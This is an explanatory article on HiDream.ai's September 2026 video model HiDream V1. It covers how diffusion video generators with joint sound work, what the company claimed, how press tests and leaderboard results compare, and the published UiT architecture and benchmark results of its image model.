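# HiDream V1 (HiDream-O1-Video-1.0), the video model HiDream.ai released in September 2026

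## How AI models generate video with sound

HiDream V1 (HiDream-O1-Video-1.0) is an AI model that turns text, images and existing video into 1080p clips of 5 to 20 seconds with synchronised sound. The Chinese company HiDream.ai announced it on 15 September 2026, as the news site 凤凰网 reported in *智象未来发布首款物理规律导向视频模型HD-V1，双榜跻身全球第一梯队* (2026).

Most recent video generators and sound generators are diffusion models, as Sharma, Navuluru and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing*. HiDream V1 appears to be one too, since HiDream.ai's release *全球AI视频模型第一梯隊再添中國力量* (2026) mentions "Diffusion Reinforcement Learning" as part of the model's training.

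### From noise to a clip

A diffusion model is a neural network that developers train to remove noise step by step until an image, a video or a sound remains. The training material is real clips. A digital clip is a long list of numbers, three for the colour of every pixel in every frame, and the developers blend those numbers with random ones. The SkyReels Team's *SkyReels-V4* (2026), a paper on a video model from the company Skywork AI, sets out the blend for a common variant, flow matching:

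noisy clip = t × real clip + (1 − t) × noise

For each training example, the developers mix the clip with noise, picking the clip's share, t, at random between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the mix is all noise, and at t = 1 it is the intact clip. The network receives the mix and t, and is trained to predict the clip minus the noise, which is the direction each number has to move. Suppose one number in the clip is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The mix is then −0.1 and the correct direction is 1.2. Following that direction for the remaining three quarters of the way adds 0.9, which gives 0.8.

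To make a new clip, the system starts from pure noise. The network predicts a direction, the system moves every number a small step in that direction, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. After a few dozen rounds, the result is a clip. A single large step would produce a blur, because pure noise is compatible with every clip the network could produce, and the best single guess is roughly their average. Each small step narrows the range of possible clips, so the next prediction is sharper.

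The text prompt steers every round. A text encoder turns the words into numbers, and the network takes these in along with the noisy clip. Many systems then strengthen the effect with classifier-free guidance, in which, as Sharma and colleagues explain, the system mixes a prediction that uses the prompt with one that ignores it. The usual formula is:

guided direction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

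At w = 1, this gives the prompted prediction unchanged. A higher w amplifies the difference the prompt made, so clips follow the prompt more closely but are usually less varied.

This loop does not calculate weight, friction or the force of a collision. If a glass in the video falls and breaks convincingly, it is because the training clips showed enough falling and breaking objects for the network to reproduce the pattern. This also applies to HiDream V1, which HiDream.ai advertises as a model built around physical laws.

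### Tokens, transformers and compression

Most recent video generators use a transformer, a type of neural network that researchers first built for text. It works on tokens, which are small units of text, image, video or sound, each represented as a vector (a row of numbers). One video token may stand for a small patch of the picture over a few frames. In the transformer's central operation, called attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the matches into weights, and uses those weights to add up the values. This allows a patch that shows a ball in mid-air to take in information from the patch that showed a hand throwing it a second earlier.

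Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples that part of the work. This makes it impractical to apply attention directly to raw video. A 1080p frame has 1,920 × 1,080 = 2,073,600 pixels, each with three colour values, which makes 6,220,800 numbers. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, or nearly 1.9 billion numbers, and HiDream V1 can produce clips of up to 20 seconds.

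Most systems therefore compress the video first with a VAE (variational autoencoder), a network that turns images or video into a smaller code and expands the code back into pixels. Diffusion runs on this code, called the latent, and the VAE produces the pixels only at the end. The VAE in Tencent's model, described in *HunyuanVideo* (2024), has typical figures. It shrinks time by a factor of 4 and height and width by 8 each, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position instead of three colour values per pixel. The ten-second clip, plus one extra frame that the formula requires, becomes 76 × 135 × 240 positions. About 2.5 million positions replace 622 million pixels, and the total falls to 39.4 million numbers, roughly a 47th of the original. The computation needed for attention falls much further, because the number of pairs falls with the square of the number of positions. Alibaba's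 developers chose the same 4 × 8 × 8 compression for their Wan models, and *Wan* (2025) cites memory use and the amount of computation as reasons why long videos are hard to handle.

A VAE cannot restore detail lost in compression, and small lettering and distant faces tend to degrade first. HiDream.ai's image model instead uses a UiT (Unified Transformer) architecture that works on raw pixels with no external VAE, according to the model page, HiDream-ai's *HiDream-O1-Image*.

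### Starting from text, an image or a video

Text-to-video generates a clip from a text prompt alone. Image-to-video animates a still image according to a text prompt. Video input is used for tasks such as continuing a clip, changing part of it, or placing a person from it in a new scene.

The SkyReels Team treats most of these as a single task, filling in what is missing. Along with the noisy video, the network receives the frames the user supplied and a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which parts are given. The mask is all zeros for text-to-video and has ones only on the first frame for image-to-video. With ones on the first several frames, the model extends a clip, and with ones on the first and last frames, it generates the motion between two stills. A mask that varies within the frame lets the model replace a figure without changing the background.

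A reference picture, such as a photograph of a person the user wants in a new scene, needs different handling because it is not a frame of the clip. SkyReels-V4 places the tokens of such pictures before the video tokens, at negative time positions, so the model can attend to the person's face without the photograph appearing in the video.

Image-to-video matters most for judging HiDream V1, because both leaderboard results that HiDream.ai published at launch are for that task. The supplied image already fixes the people, the setting and the style. The model has to add movement, camera work and sound, and keep a face recognisable as it turns. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model creates a scene from text alone.

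### Sound after the picture, or together with it

Sharma and colleagues define picture and sound as matching when the sounds come from things on screen and each sound plays during the frames that show its cause. Even a slight delay, such as a bang that comes just after a door shuts, seems like a mistake to viewers.

The older method is to finish a silent video and then have another model generate the audio. If the video shows someone walking on gravel, the audio model has to infer from the frames when each foot lands and add a crunch at that moment. According to *Schrodinger Audio-Visual Editor* (2025), this staged design is simple and modular but lets errors accumulate. The method is still in use. On 30 November 2026, ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Audio 1.5* (2026) presented a model that generates dialogue, effects and music from a reference video. It can deliver voices and effects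 as separate tracks, which is useful to an editor who has already cut the scene.

When a model adds sound to a finished video, it cannot change the picture. If a character's mouth moves for one second and the line takes two, no soundtrack will fit. HiDream.ai lists lip movements, actions, ambient noise and physical sound effects as the areas where sound and image fail to match when they are generated in separate stages. The sound of an impact can come too early or too late, or it can sound wrong because a few frames may not show whether a box is full or empty. Ambient noise can suit the wrong place, or continue unchanged when the shot cuts from a street to a kitchen.

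*MAVIN* (Liu et al., 2026) also reports accumulated errors and weak timing in staged pipelines. *CineDub* (2026) adds that when separate models generate the speech and the sound effects, the two may not fit together acoustically, and the effects model sometimes produces "ghost speech", a voice-like noise that spoils the mix. Most of these accounts come from people building the alternative to staged systems, who have some reason to emphasize the faults.

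In joint generation, picture and sound emerge from noise together, and each can still adjust to the other. Giving the same prompt to two separate models does not achieve this. In that case

p(video, sound | prompt) = p(video | prompt) × p(sound | prompt)

so the two agree only as far as the prompt forces them to, and the words "footsteps on gravel" do not fix the moment of any step. There has to be a link in the network itself or in the training objective. Several commercial systems now have one. *OmniVAE* (2026) lists OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 among those that generate video with synchronised sound, so HiDream V1 is in ordinary company here.

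Joint models make mistakes of their own. *ALIVE* (2026) reports high error rates in lip movement when a scene has several speakers, and voices that sound mechanical, especially in multilingual speech. In the sample clips in *JoVA* (2025), one joint model, UniVerse-1, drops words, and another, Ovi, freezes and mispronounces words. *JoVA* introduces a competing model, so its samples are decent evidence that these faults occur but poor evidence of how often. Compression adds another difficulty. In most joint systems, developers train the video and audio VAEs separately, so the generator has to learn how the two codes correspond.

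### SkyReels-V4, a joint generator

SkyReels-V4, which Skywork AI described in February 2026, produces up to 15 seconds of 1080p video with sound, at 32 frames a second. Two transformers of the same design run side by side, one for video and one for audio. The developers started the video branch from an existing text-to-video model and trained the audio branch from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, most of them speech. A multimodal language model encodes one prompt for both picture and sound, and both branches use the result. Users don't need to use a special format, because another component rewrites their text into a structured description with separate labels for dialogue, singing, sound effects and music.

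The audio and video transformers exchange information in every block. The audio tokens first attend to the video tokens to take in information about the picture, and the video tokens then attend to the updated audio tokens. Because this exchange also repeats in every denoising step, the model can align the sight of a drumstick hitting a drum with its sound before either is final.

A model that generates video and sound together must also align them in time, and the two streams run at different rates. Five seconds of video become 21 compressed frames, while five seconds of audio become 218 tokens, about ten for each frame. A transformer marks each token's place in time with a positional encoding. If the positions in both streams were numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the first half second of audio would line up with the whole video. The SkyReels Team therefore multiplies the audio positions by 21/218,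 or about 0.096. Audio token 109, halfway through the sound, then has position 10.5, halfway through the video.

During joint training, each branch receives the other's noisy tokens and predicts its own direction from noise to data, and the developers minimise the sum of the two errors. They also screened the speech clips with SyncNet, a network that measures how well mouth movements fit a voice, and kept only those with a small offset. Without a filter like this, the model would learn from badly dubbed films to generate speech that doesn't match the speaker's mouth.

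HiDream V1's main model produces the whole clip at low resolution, along with a few sharp keyframes, and another model then raises the resolution and fills in frames. When a user edits an existing video, the audio branch generates a soundtrack from scratch to suit the changed picture.

SkyReels-V4's developers had 50 professional evaluators score its clips and those of commercial rivals on five criteria, including synchronisation. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of joint generation, because the products also differ in training data, size and much else. HiDream.ai claims that HiDream V1 also uses joint generation, with text, video and audio constraining one another as the clip is generated. Its release does not give the block design, token rates or training objective that would allow a detailed comparison with SkyReels-V4.

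### The kinds of evidence about HiDream V1

There are five kinds of evidence about the model. The first is HiDream.ai's own announcement. The second is published research on the company's architecture and on training with reward models, which score outputs, usually by predicting which one people would prefer. The third is blind preference votes, in which people choose between two clips without knowing which model made which. Leaderboards convert these votes into Elo ratings. The fourth is tests by technology reporters, including three in *从海拉鲁到现实世界*, which the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 published on 30 September 2026. The fifth is controlled benchmarks, which give every model the same prompts and score particular faults in physics or sound.

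## What HiDream.ai announced, and how the model can be used

HiDream.ai launched HiDream V1 in China on 15 September 2026. The business site 钛媒体 reported the launch that afternoon in a short notice, *智象发布首款物理规律导向视频模型* (2026), and 凤凰网 published its report that evening. The company issued its international release through the newswire Media OutReach on 17 September. The model is called HD-V1 in the launch-day reports and HiDream V1 for short in the international release.

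The two launch-day reports describe the model in nearly the same sentence, including the claim that it produces a finished clip with one click. Both outlets were probably working from a text supplied by HiDream.ai, so their reports do not count as independent confirmation. Almost every specification in circulation comes from the company.

### The company

HiDream.ai (智象未来 in Chinese) develops models that generate images and video. Tao Mei is its founder and chief executive, and Ting Yao is its chief technology officer. According to the World Economic Forum's *HiDream.ai* profile, the company was founded in 2023 and is based in Haidian, a district of Beijing. HiDream.ai also datelines its releases from Beijing. The press in Anhui province, however, treats it as a local firm. Anhuinews' *HiDream.ai Releases Interactive 'World Model'* (2026), a translated story from the Hefei Evening News, places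 it in Hefei, the provincial capital. The company has ties to the city through the investment platform Hefei Industrial Investment, which has invested in three consecutive funding rounds.

In July 2026 the company raised RMB 1.5 billion, a little over US$200 million, in a Series C round (*HiDream.ai Raises RMB 1.5 Billion Series C to Advance Native Omni-modal*, 2026). The four lead investors included ICBC Capital and a Sichuan technology fund of China's National Social Security Fund. With two earlier rounds, the company had raised more than RMB 2.1 billion in three months. On the day it launched HiDream V1, it also announced a C+ round of undisclosed size, with money from ICBC Capital, 新微资本 (Xinwei Capital) and 交子资本 (Jiaozi Capital), a state-owned investment platform in Chengdu. The readers of the launch publicity therefore included investors as well as users.

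HiDream.ai had released video models before HiDream V1. *一家AI初创公司，凭什么跻身全球视频模型第一梯队？* (2026), a promotional column by 庆福 republished on DoNews, dates the first to May 2024, when the company opened a video generator based on a diffusion transformer to the public, along with a product called vivago.ai. HiDream.ai claimed more than 50 million professional users and 40,000 business customers across all its products in July, before it released HiDream V1.

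### Inputs and output

In its release, the company lists text, images and video as inputs, followed by the Chinese equivalent of "and so on", so it is unclear whether the model also accepts audio such as a voice recording or music. The company also does not state there how many reference images a user can supply, how long an input video can be, or which picture formats are available.

HiDream.ai says the model produces 1080p video of any length from 5 to 20 seconds. 雷峰网 checked the files of the three clips from its own tests and found 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at a constant 30 frames a second, which matches the claimed resolution.

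A developer can generate video at a lower resolution and then enlarge it, as Skywork AI does with SkyReels-V4, so the final resolution is not a reliable measure of how much detail the model generated. HiDream.ai did not explain in its release how its model produces 1080p video.

### A plan before the picture

HiDream.ai summarizes its approach as planning first, then joint generation, then alignment with a multimodal reward. The first two steps happen each time a user requests a clip, while alignment happens during training. Nothing in the release suggests that the reward model also checks the finished clip before the user receives it.

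*实测智象视频模型* (2026), a hands-on test by the Chinese technology site 智东西, gives the fullest account of the planning step. One module first analyses what the user wants, then a multimodal understanding model writes a structured shot plan before generation begins. According to the company's release and the launch-day report in 凤凰网, the plan covers the shot's length, the place, the characters and their expressions, the action, framing, camera movement, dialogue and background sound.

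If a user types "An old man is feeding pigeons and one lands on his hat," a shot plan might look like the table below. The entries are invented for illustration and are not output from HiDream V1.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Duration | 9 seconds, a single shot |
| Scene | Small city square, early morning, wet paving, low sun from the left |
| Character | Man of about 75 on a bench, grey overcoat, brown felt hat; calm, later amused |
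| Action | Throws grain (0–2 s); pigeons crowd in (2–5 s); one lands and tips the hat forward (5–6.5 s); he keeps still and smiles (6.5–9 s) |
| Framing | Medium shot, man left of centre, empty space above the hat |
| Camera | Slow push towards him from 2 s, stopping as the bird lands |
| Dialogue | "Well, good morning," at 7.5 s |
| Sound | Grain on stone, cooing, wingbeats loudest at 5 s, faint traffic |

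The user's twelve words specify only the man, the pigeons, the feeding and the hat, so the planner has to guess the rest. The guesses are useful because they give the generator one consistent set of instructions. For example, if the bird lands at 5 seconds, the wingbeats, the tipping hat and the end of the camera move can all be timed to that moment.

The model can also guess wrong about what the user intended. 智东西 deliberately left one character out of a rap lyric in its prompt, and the performer in the clip delivered the complete line. That would be the right correction for a typing error, but not for a songwriter who had left the character out on purpose. HiDream.ai did not explain whether users can read or change the plan before the model generates the clip.

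Planning of this kind is also less unusual than the launch publicity suggests. SkyReels-V4 has a component that rewrites the user's text into a labelled description, and 雷峰网 treated prompt processing as a normal part of all three products in its comparison. If a separate language model writes the plan, as the account in 智东西 implies, some of the "understanding" that HiDream.ai advertises comes from that model. Users could then get part of the benefit by pasting their own detailed plan into a rival video generator. The release does not describe the components in enough detail to show whether a separate model writes the plan.

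### Letting the model choose the length

HiDream.ai says that duration is one of the fields HiDream V1 fills in, and that the model works out how long the events need and picks a length between 5 and 20 seconds. With most generators, the user or the product sets the length first, so a long action may have to fit into five seconds, or a short one may have to fill ten. When a short action is stretched this way, HiDream.ai says, the picture lingers after the action has finished or everything happens in slow motion.

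An ordinary diffusion model denoises all the frames of a clip together, so it cannot lengthen the clip partway through. If HiDream V1 works this way, the length has to be set before denoising starts, and the planner is the natural place to set it.

HiDream.ai also saves a good deal of computation when the model selects a short clip. At 30 frames a second, a 7-second clip has 210 frames and a 20-second clip has 600. If every token attends to every other, the longer clip needs about eight times as many comparisons, since (600/210)² is roughly 8.2.

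Press tests provide a little evidence that the length of the clips does vary. 智东西 gave the model a reference picture of a cat and a prompt that the reporter judged too short to fill ten seconds. The model returned a seven-second clip in which a bird called and the cat lifted its head, with no extra events added as filler. 雷峰网 tested three scenes with a target of 10 seconds each. HiDream V1 returned two clips of 10.07 seconds and one of 7.93, while the two rival products tested returned clips of about 8 seconds for all three scenes.

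Four clips are too few to show that the model sets suitable lengths, but they vary as one would expect if content influences length. The 7.93-second clip was about a fifth shorter than the target, so an editor with a ten-second gap to fill would have to generate it again or stretch it. The release presents automatic duration as a convenience and does not mention a way to set an exact length.

### Sound and physics "built in"

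HiDream.ai says joint generation lets movement in the picture influence the rhythm of the sound, and lets dialogue and effects help shape the mood of a shot. 凤凰网 also claims that background noise and music change when the shot cuts, and that a speaker's breathing and lip movements both match the words. Yao says the company designed the architecture from the start to represent all three kinds of data together.

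Good synchronisation supports the claim about quality more than the claim about design. Users can check whether the sound fits a clip, but it is much harder to tell why it fits, because a careful staged system can also put a footstep in the right place.

HiDream.ai makes a broader claim about physics, saying it has brought gravity, inertia, collision, deformation, materials, light and continuity of space into the model's "generation logic". This could mean that the system runs a physics simulator, which would calculate the path of a ball before drawing it. It could also mean that the planner writes physical consequences into the shot plan, such as a hat tipping when a bird lands, or that training favours clips that look physically plausible. The company's release doesn't mention a simulator. It explicitly supports only the last reading, by listing physical plausibility among the qualities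 that the reward model scores.

One of the company-friendly examples in 庆福's column helps to show the difference. In a clip of a Formula 1 car passing the camera, the engine note slides from high to low, as it does at a real track. This is the Doppler effect: sound waves bunch up in front of a moving source and spread out behind it. For a car that drives almost straight past the listener,

pitch approaching ÷ pitch receding = (c + v) / (c − v)

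where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second, and v is the speed of the car. At 300 kilometres an hour, v is about 83 metres a second and the ratio is 1.64, a drop of between eight and nine semitones. At half that speed the drop is only about four. A system with a working model of the physics would match the drop to the speed of the car on screen. A system that had learned from racing footage would produce a falling note too, because nearly every recording of a passing car has one. 庆福 reports the slide but no measurement of it, so the example fits either explanation.

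HiDream.ai goes further and says that the model builds an understanding of how the moving world works, rather than just imitating appearances. 雷峰网 was more cautious, even in a favourable review, and wrote that a clip that agrees with common sense does not prove that the model has physical knowledge it can apply to new situations. That is the fairer reading of the launch material, in which the company states a goal and shows clips where the model appears to meet it.

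### A family of four models

HiDream V1 completes a set of four models that, according to HiDream.ai, share its UiT architecture. HiDream-O1-Image interprets and generates pictures. HiDream-O1-World, launched on 17 August 2026, turns a prompt or a photograph into a 3D scene that users can explore and edit. HiDream-O1-Embodied handles spatial reasoning and action planning for robots. HiDream V1 adds movement over time, and the company calls the whole set a closed loop of world models. That label fits HiDream-O1-World better than HiDream V1, because a user can act inside an interactive scene and see it respond, whereas HiDream V1 produces a finished clip.

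HiDream.ai's accounts of its World model's ranking on the WBench benchmark differ and need some care. *HiDream.ai Advances Its Native Omni-Modal Roadmap* (2026) reported first place on the navigation sub-board, while the September release claimed first place on the overall board. A day after that release, 智东西 still gave the sub-board ranking. The release also placed HiDream V1 fourth and eighth on two image-to-video leaderboards, but these rankings are better taken from the leaderboards themselves.

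### Getting access

On 17 September HiDream.ai said HiDream V1 was in internal testing and that it planned to open the model soon on its online platform, HiHarness. Some outsiders already had access. The two leaderboards must have received clips before the launch, since the launch news included their rankings, and 智东西 published a hands-on report on 18 September.

Those reporters used the model much as an ordinary customer would. For one clip, they dictated a casual request about a tired man who stops to stroke a dog on his way home from work, and attached a picture from the middle of the story. The model generated the rest of the sequence, in which the man strokes the dog, the dog runs off, and he gets up a little unsteadily. The reporters didn't have to specify lenses or timings, which makes the model appealing to people who have never written a film script.

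雷峰网 ran its tests on HiHarness with the default settings that users normally get. Its article is dated 30 September, but an article under the same headline appeared on the Chinese portal NetEase on the evening of 17 September, the day HiDream.ai was still describing internal testing. The reporters had probably used the model by then, perhaps through early press access, so their article does not show that the platform had opened to the public by 30 September.

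The September coverage gives no date for opening HiHarness to everyone. HiDream.ai announced no price per clip or per second, no subscription fee, and no API, which would let developers call the model from their own software. Developers might be able to use the model through Token Hub, a platform that offers the company's models in standardised form, but the July funding release that mentions the platform came out seven weeks before HiDream V1 and does not name the model.

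### What the launch material leaves out

HiDream.ai did not disclose HiDream V1's parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size, or how much computing power it used in training. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model performs well because of a better design or because it is larger or was trained with more computing power. The company presents the launch rankings as a vindication of its architecture.

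The release also gives no information about training data. The nearest clue is in the July funding announcement, where HiDream.ai said partnerships with film companies would widen its access to "high-quality content data". One new investor, the producer Huace Film & TV, planned to develop a corpus with the company. It is unclear whether HiDream V1 was trained on any of that material, and a large contribution is unlikely because the model was released only two months later. The training data matters for copyright. It also matters for testing, because a model trained on thousands of scenes similar to a prompt may do well on that prompt but be unable to handle an unfamiliar one.

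HiDream.ai also did not offer the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let others run it on their own machines, though it has published a version of its image model that developers can download and load with a few lines of code. People who want to test HiDream V1 therefore depend on the company's service. HiDream.ai could change the model behind that service without their noticing, so a researcher who repeats the wok or drum test in six months may be testing a different model.

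No technical report accompanied the release. 智东西 links the model's development to three 2026 conference papers, on sampling during reinforcement learning, control of generation quality and preserving a person's identity. These papers can explain parts of the training, but they do not describe the finished system. 庆福's column mentions that the team has also explored combining diffusion with autoregression, in which a model generates each piece of material based on the pieces before it. The column does not state whether HiDream V1 uses this hybrid.

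Safety is harder to assess from launch publicity. Companies don't normally put their terms of use, rules on imitating real people or results of misuse testing in a press release, so their absence from this one is weak evidence that HiDream.ai lacks them. Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require service providers to label AI-generated video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. 庆福 also writes that HiDream.ai was among the first Chinese multimodal companies to complete official filings for both its model and its algorithm, but the column gives no filing number and does not connect the claim to HiDream V1. A company would need such filings anyway to offer a service to the public in China, and they would not show how readily the model produces a convincing fake of a real person.

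## The architecture HiDream.ai has published

HiDream.ai says HiDream V1 shares the UiT architecture of its other models, but the detailed public account of UiT covers only still images. That account is the company's May 2026 technical report on HiDream-O1-Image, which comes in two sizes. Anyone can download the version with 8 billion parameters (8B). The company has kept the larger version, HiDream-O1-Image-Pro, closed and says it has more than 200 billion parameters.

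### What UiT replaces

A typical image generator runs three separately trained networks in sequence: a text encoder, a diffusion transformer and a VAE. HiDream.ai's researchers argue that the VAE loses fine detail, and that the text encoder's vectors may not suit the image generator because the encoder learned language separately. Earlier pixel-based models had dropped the VAE, but most kept the separate text encoder.

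In UiT, one transformer does all three jobs. The 8B version starts from an existing Alibaba model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes in text and images and answers in text, so it can already relate words to images before HiDream.ai trains it to generate images. The researchers add one layer to take in patches of pixels, another to output patches, and a special token that represents how noisy the image is.

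Two components remain outside the transformer. One is SigLIP 2, a visual encoder that processes reference images. The other is a "prompt agent" that reasons about the layout, subjects and physical logic of a request, then rewrites it as a detailed prompt. According to HiDream.ai's model page, the agent is a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, nearly four times the size of the generator.

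### From pixels to tokens

To make a picture of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, the system starts with noise of that size and cuts it into squares that do not overlap. The technical report does not give the size of the squares, but the released code uses 32 × 32 pixels:

2,048 ÷ 32 = 64 patches along each side

64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens

32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values in each token

The 4,096 patches, with 3,072 values each, contain all 12,582,912 colour values in the picture. A learned layer then converts each patch into a vector of the width the transformer uses.

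A model with a VAE would need more tokens for the same picture. Compression like HunyuanVideo's turns the picture into 256 × 256 positions of 16 numbers each. Latent models commonly group these positions two by two, which makes 16,384 tokens of 64 numbers each. UiT has a quarter as many tokens and therefore a sixteenth as many comparisons in attention, but each of its tokens contains 48 times as many numbers.

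The prompt enters as text tokens from Qwen3-VL's vocabulary. For editing, or for placing a particular person in a new scene, SigLIP 2 turns the reference images into vectors, and a learned projection maps them into the same space as the text tokens. The system joins the text tokens, image vectors and noisy patches into one sequence.

### Attention and prediction

Text and reference tokens attend only to earlier tokens, as in a language model, so the network can process text the way Qwen3-VL learned to. The noisy patches attend to all tokens, including one another, so a patch of lake at the bottom of a picture can use information from the mountain it should reflect. Since text tokens never attend to the noisy patches, the noise cannot affect the network's representation of the prompt.

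An outside developer, chinoll (2026), has confirmed the main features of this design in code. *Add HiDream-O1 transformer and image generation pipeline* adapts the model for Diffusers, a widely used software library, and generates 2,048 × 2,048 images from raw colour patches without a VAE. The standard Qwen3-VL code could not run the image path because of the patch layers and the two kinds of attention.

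For each noisy patch, the network predicts the clean patch. SkyReels-V4 predicts the direction from noise to data instead, but one prediction converts into the other:

direction = (predicted clean patch − noisy patch) ÷ (1 − t)

In the earlier example, a clean value of 0.8 had become −0.1 at t = 0.25. The formula gives 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, the same direction as before.

The choice of prediction target matters when a token holds 3,072 values. Pixels in a clean patch depend heavily on their neighbours, so a patch of blue sky takes little information to describe. Noise values are unrelated to one another, so a network that had to predict noise, alone or as part of a direction, would need to carry thousands of separate values through every layer.

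### The training objective

HiDream.ai describes its training loss, the error that training reduces, in words. As a formula it is:

loss = flow-matching loss + a × LPIPS loss + b × DINO loss

The company did not publish the weights a and b. Pixel error alone is a poor guide to how a picture looks, so LPIPS and DINO also compare the predicted image with the real one, using the features of an existing vision network. For example, blurring a patch of hair into an even brown looks wrong, but it may produce a smaller pixel error than moving the strands one pixel to the left, which nobody would notice.

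For the flow-matching part, a similar model gives a formula that HiDream.ai leaves out. Zhang, Hu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *HiUni*, built a Baidu model that also generates patches of 32 × 32 pixels and predicts the clean image. They convert the prediction into a direction and square the error. Apart from a limit that stops them dividing by nearly zero, this works out as:

flow-matching loss = (predicted clean image − real clean image)² ÷ (1 − t)²

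An error of a given size has a weight of 4 at t = 0.5, when the mix is half noise, and 100 at t = 0.9, when the image is almost finished. Small errors late in the process therefore still count heavily, which helps with sharp lettering and skin texture. HiDream.ai may weight the noise levels differently.

### Training in stages

The developers raised the resolution in three stages. At 512 × 512 pixels a picture is only 256 tokens, so the model could learn from billions of image–text pairs. It also trained on plain text and on questions about images, to keep Qwen3-VL's abilities. At 1,024 × 1,024 (1,024 tokens) they added editing and reference images. They used the last stage for images above 2,048 × 2,048 and for fine detail.

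Some of the training material came from video. Two frames of one clip can serve as a before-and-after pair for editing, and frames from several clips make up the multi-panel pictures that train the model to draw storyboards. The researchers also included many posters, slides and documents. They removed about a fifth of the candidates as near-duplicates and used Qwen3-VL to write the prompts.

Next they fine-tuned the model on several hundred thousand selected samples. Earlier training had favoured some noise levels over others, but now they sampled all levels evenly, which trained the model more on the late denoising steps. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with reward models.

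The finished model takes about 50 denoising steps. HiDream.ai also trained a faster version, HiDream-O1-Image-Dev, which takes 28. This is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's results with less work:

total loss = DMD loss + c × diffusion loss + d × adversarial loss

The DMD (distribution matching distillation) loss brings the distribution of the student's images closer to the teacher's. The diffusion loss keeps training stable. The adversarial loss trains another network to distinguish the student's images from real ones, and trains the student to produce images that are harder to distinguish.

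By default, the full model uses classifier-free guidance, which normally doubles the number of predictions per picture to about 100. The fast version runs without guidance and makes 28, so the saving in computation is proportionally larger than the reduction in steps.

### Results

HiDream.ai's researchers compared both sizes with open and commercial models. The table gives some of their figures; higher is better throughout.

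| Benchmark | What it scores | 8B | Pro (200B+) | Qwen-Image (27B) | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Right objects, numbers, colours and positions | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| DPG | Long, detailed prompts | 89.83 | 90.30 | 88.32 | 85.98 |
| HPSv3 | Predicted human preference | 10.37 | 10.47 | 9.94 | 10.21 |
| CVTG-2K | Correct words, with several texts in one picture | 0.913 | 0.922 | 0.829 | 0.900 |
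| LongText-Bench, English | Long passages of text | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.943 | 0.960 |
| ImgEdit | Editing, out of 5 | 4.14 | 4.51 | 4.27 (edit version) | 4.73 |

On these tests the 8B model is strongest at following prompts and rendering text. It is weaker at editing, where it trails Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit. On GenEval's counting test it scores 0.79, against 0.89 for Qwen-Image. The Pro version has at least 25 times as many parameters but scores only slightly higher on most of these tests. The clearest exception is ImgEdit's test of extracting an object from a picture, where the 8B model scores 2.05 and the Pro version 4.35.

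HiDream.ai promotes its 8-billion-parameter model as a match for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen-Image. This comparison counts Qwen-Image's 7-billion-parameter text encoder but not HiDream.ai's own 31-billion-parameter prompt agent. The researchers do not say whether the agent rewrote the benchmark prompts. If it did, HiDream.ai's system used 39 billion parameters in total, more than Qwen-Image.

The 8B model did less well in an outside test by Zhang and colleagues at Baidu. They used Qwen-Image-Bench, a newer benchmark, because scores on many older ones are close to the maximum. With English prompts, the model scored 47.59, against an official 48.48 for Qwen-Image. It was slightly ahead on image quality, and most of the gap came from creativity, where it scored 41.05 against 45.37. Baidu competes with both companies and did not rerun Qwen-Image, so a difference of less than one point should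 not count for much. The result suggests that the two models are roughly equal, which is still good for a generator of this size.

### A mixed reception

Users disagreed sharply about the open model. One member of Reddit's r/StableDiffusion praised how well it followed complicated prompts and found it twice as fast as a recent version of Qwen-Image on the same graphics card, but often saw a pattern of small squares across the picture and got very bad results from a prompt for a seated man holding his foot. Another member called the model "utterly deficient" and wanted the leaderboard Artificial Analysis to investigate how it had scored so well in user votes.

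雷峰网 tested the model on five practical jobs in July 2026. It produced a clean poster for sparkling water, with correct lettering, in four formats. It kept a dog's red scarf the same through a four-panel comic but left out the dialogue until the reporter asked for it. Four of five water-cycle diagrams were correct, and in the fifth the groundwater flowed the wrong way. The weakest result was a fitness app screen that looked convincing at a glance but spelled the unit of energy four ways, including "kcl" and "kcs". When a prompt did not specify the text, as with shop signs in street scenes, the model tended to fill the space with shapes that only resembled writing.

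People may disagree partly because they used different versions. The technical report attributes the leaderboard debut to HiDream-O1-Image, but the model page attributes it to HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604, a distilled version the company released on 14 May, six days after the first weights. HiDream-ai's *HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604 for Text-to-Image Generation* pairs that version with its own prompt refiner. If the model page is right, someone who downloaded the first release and typed a short prompt was not running the system voters had liked. The Reddit user found that vague prompts gave nearly the same picture each time.

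梁, a reporter for 雷峰网, defended the model on different grounds, arguing that the 8B version was meant to prove the architecture and that the 200B+ version was the proper rival to GPT Image 2. In *HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 刷新国产图像生成模型纪录* (2026), 梁 then tested a closed commercial model, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, against Google's Nano Banana 2. Both were asked for a porcelain bottle with an eight-line poem in raised lettering. HiDream's model rendered the poem fairly completely, while Google's garbled it. 梁 judged the two close overall, but found HiDream's model more exact and Google's more inventive.

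The comparison covered three prompts. 梁 called it blind but hid the names only from readers, so 梁's own judgments were not blind. 智东西 also rated the commercial model highly after more than a dozen trials, though in one street scene a Japanese taxi drove on the wrong side of the road. These tests suggest that the closed model is better than the open one. They do not show that size made the difference, because version 1.5 may not be the 200B+ model and HiDream.ai may also have changed the training.

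### Is it better to remove the VAE?

HiDream.ai credits its text scores largely to working without a VAE. This is plausible, because compression loses details such as the thin strokes of letters. But HiDream.ai also put many posters and documents in the training set and rewarded legible text during reinforcement learning. Either choice could have raised the scores even in a model with a VAE.

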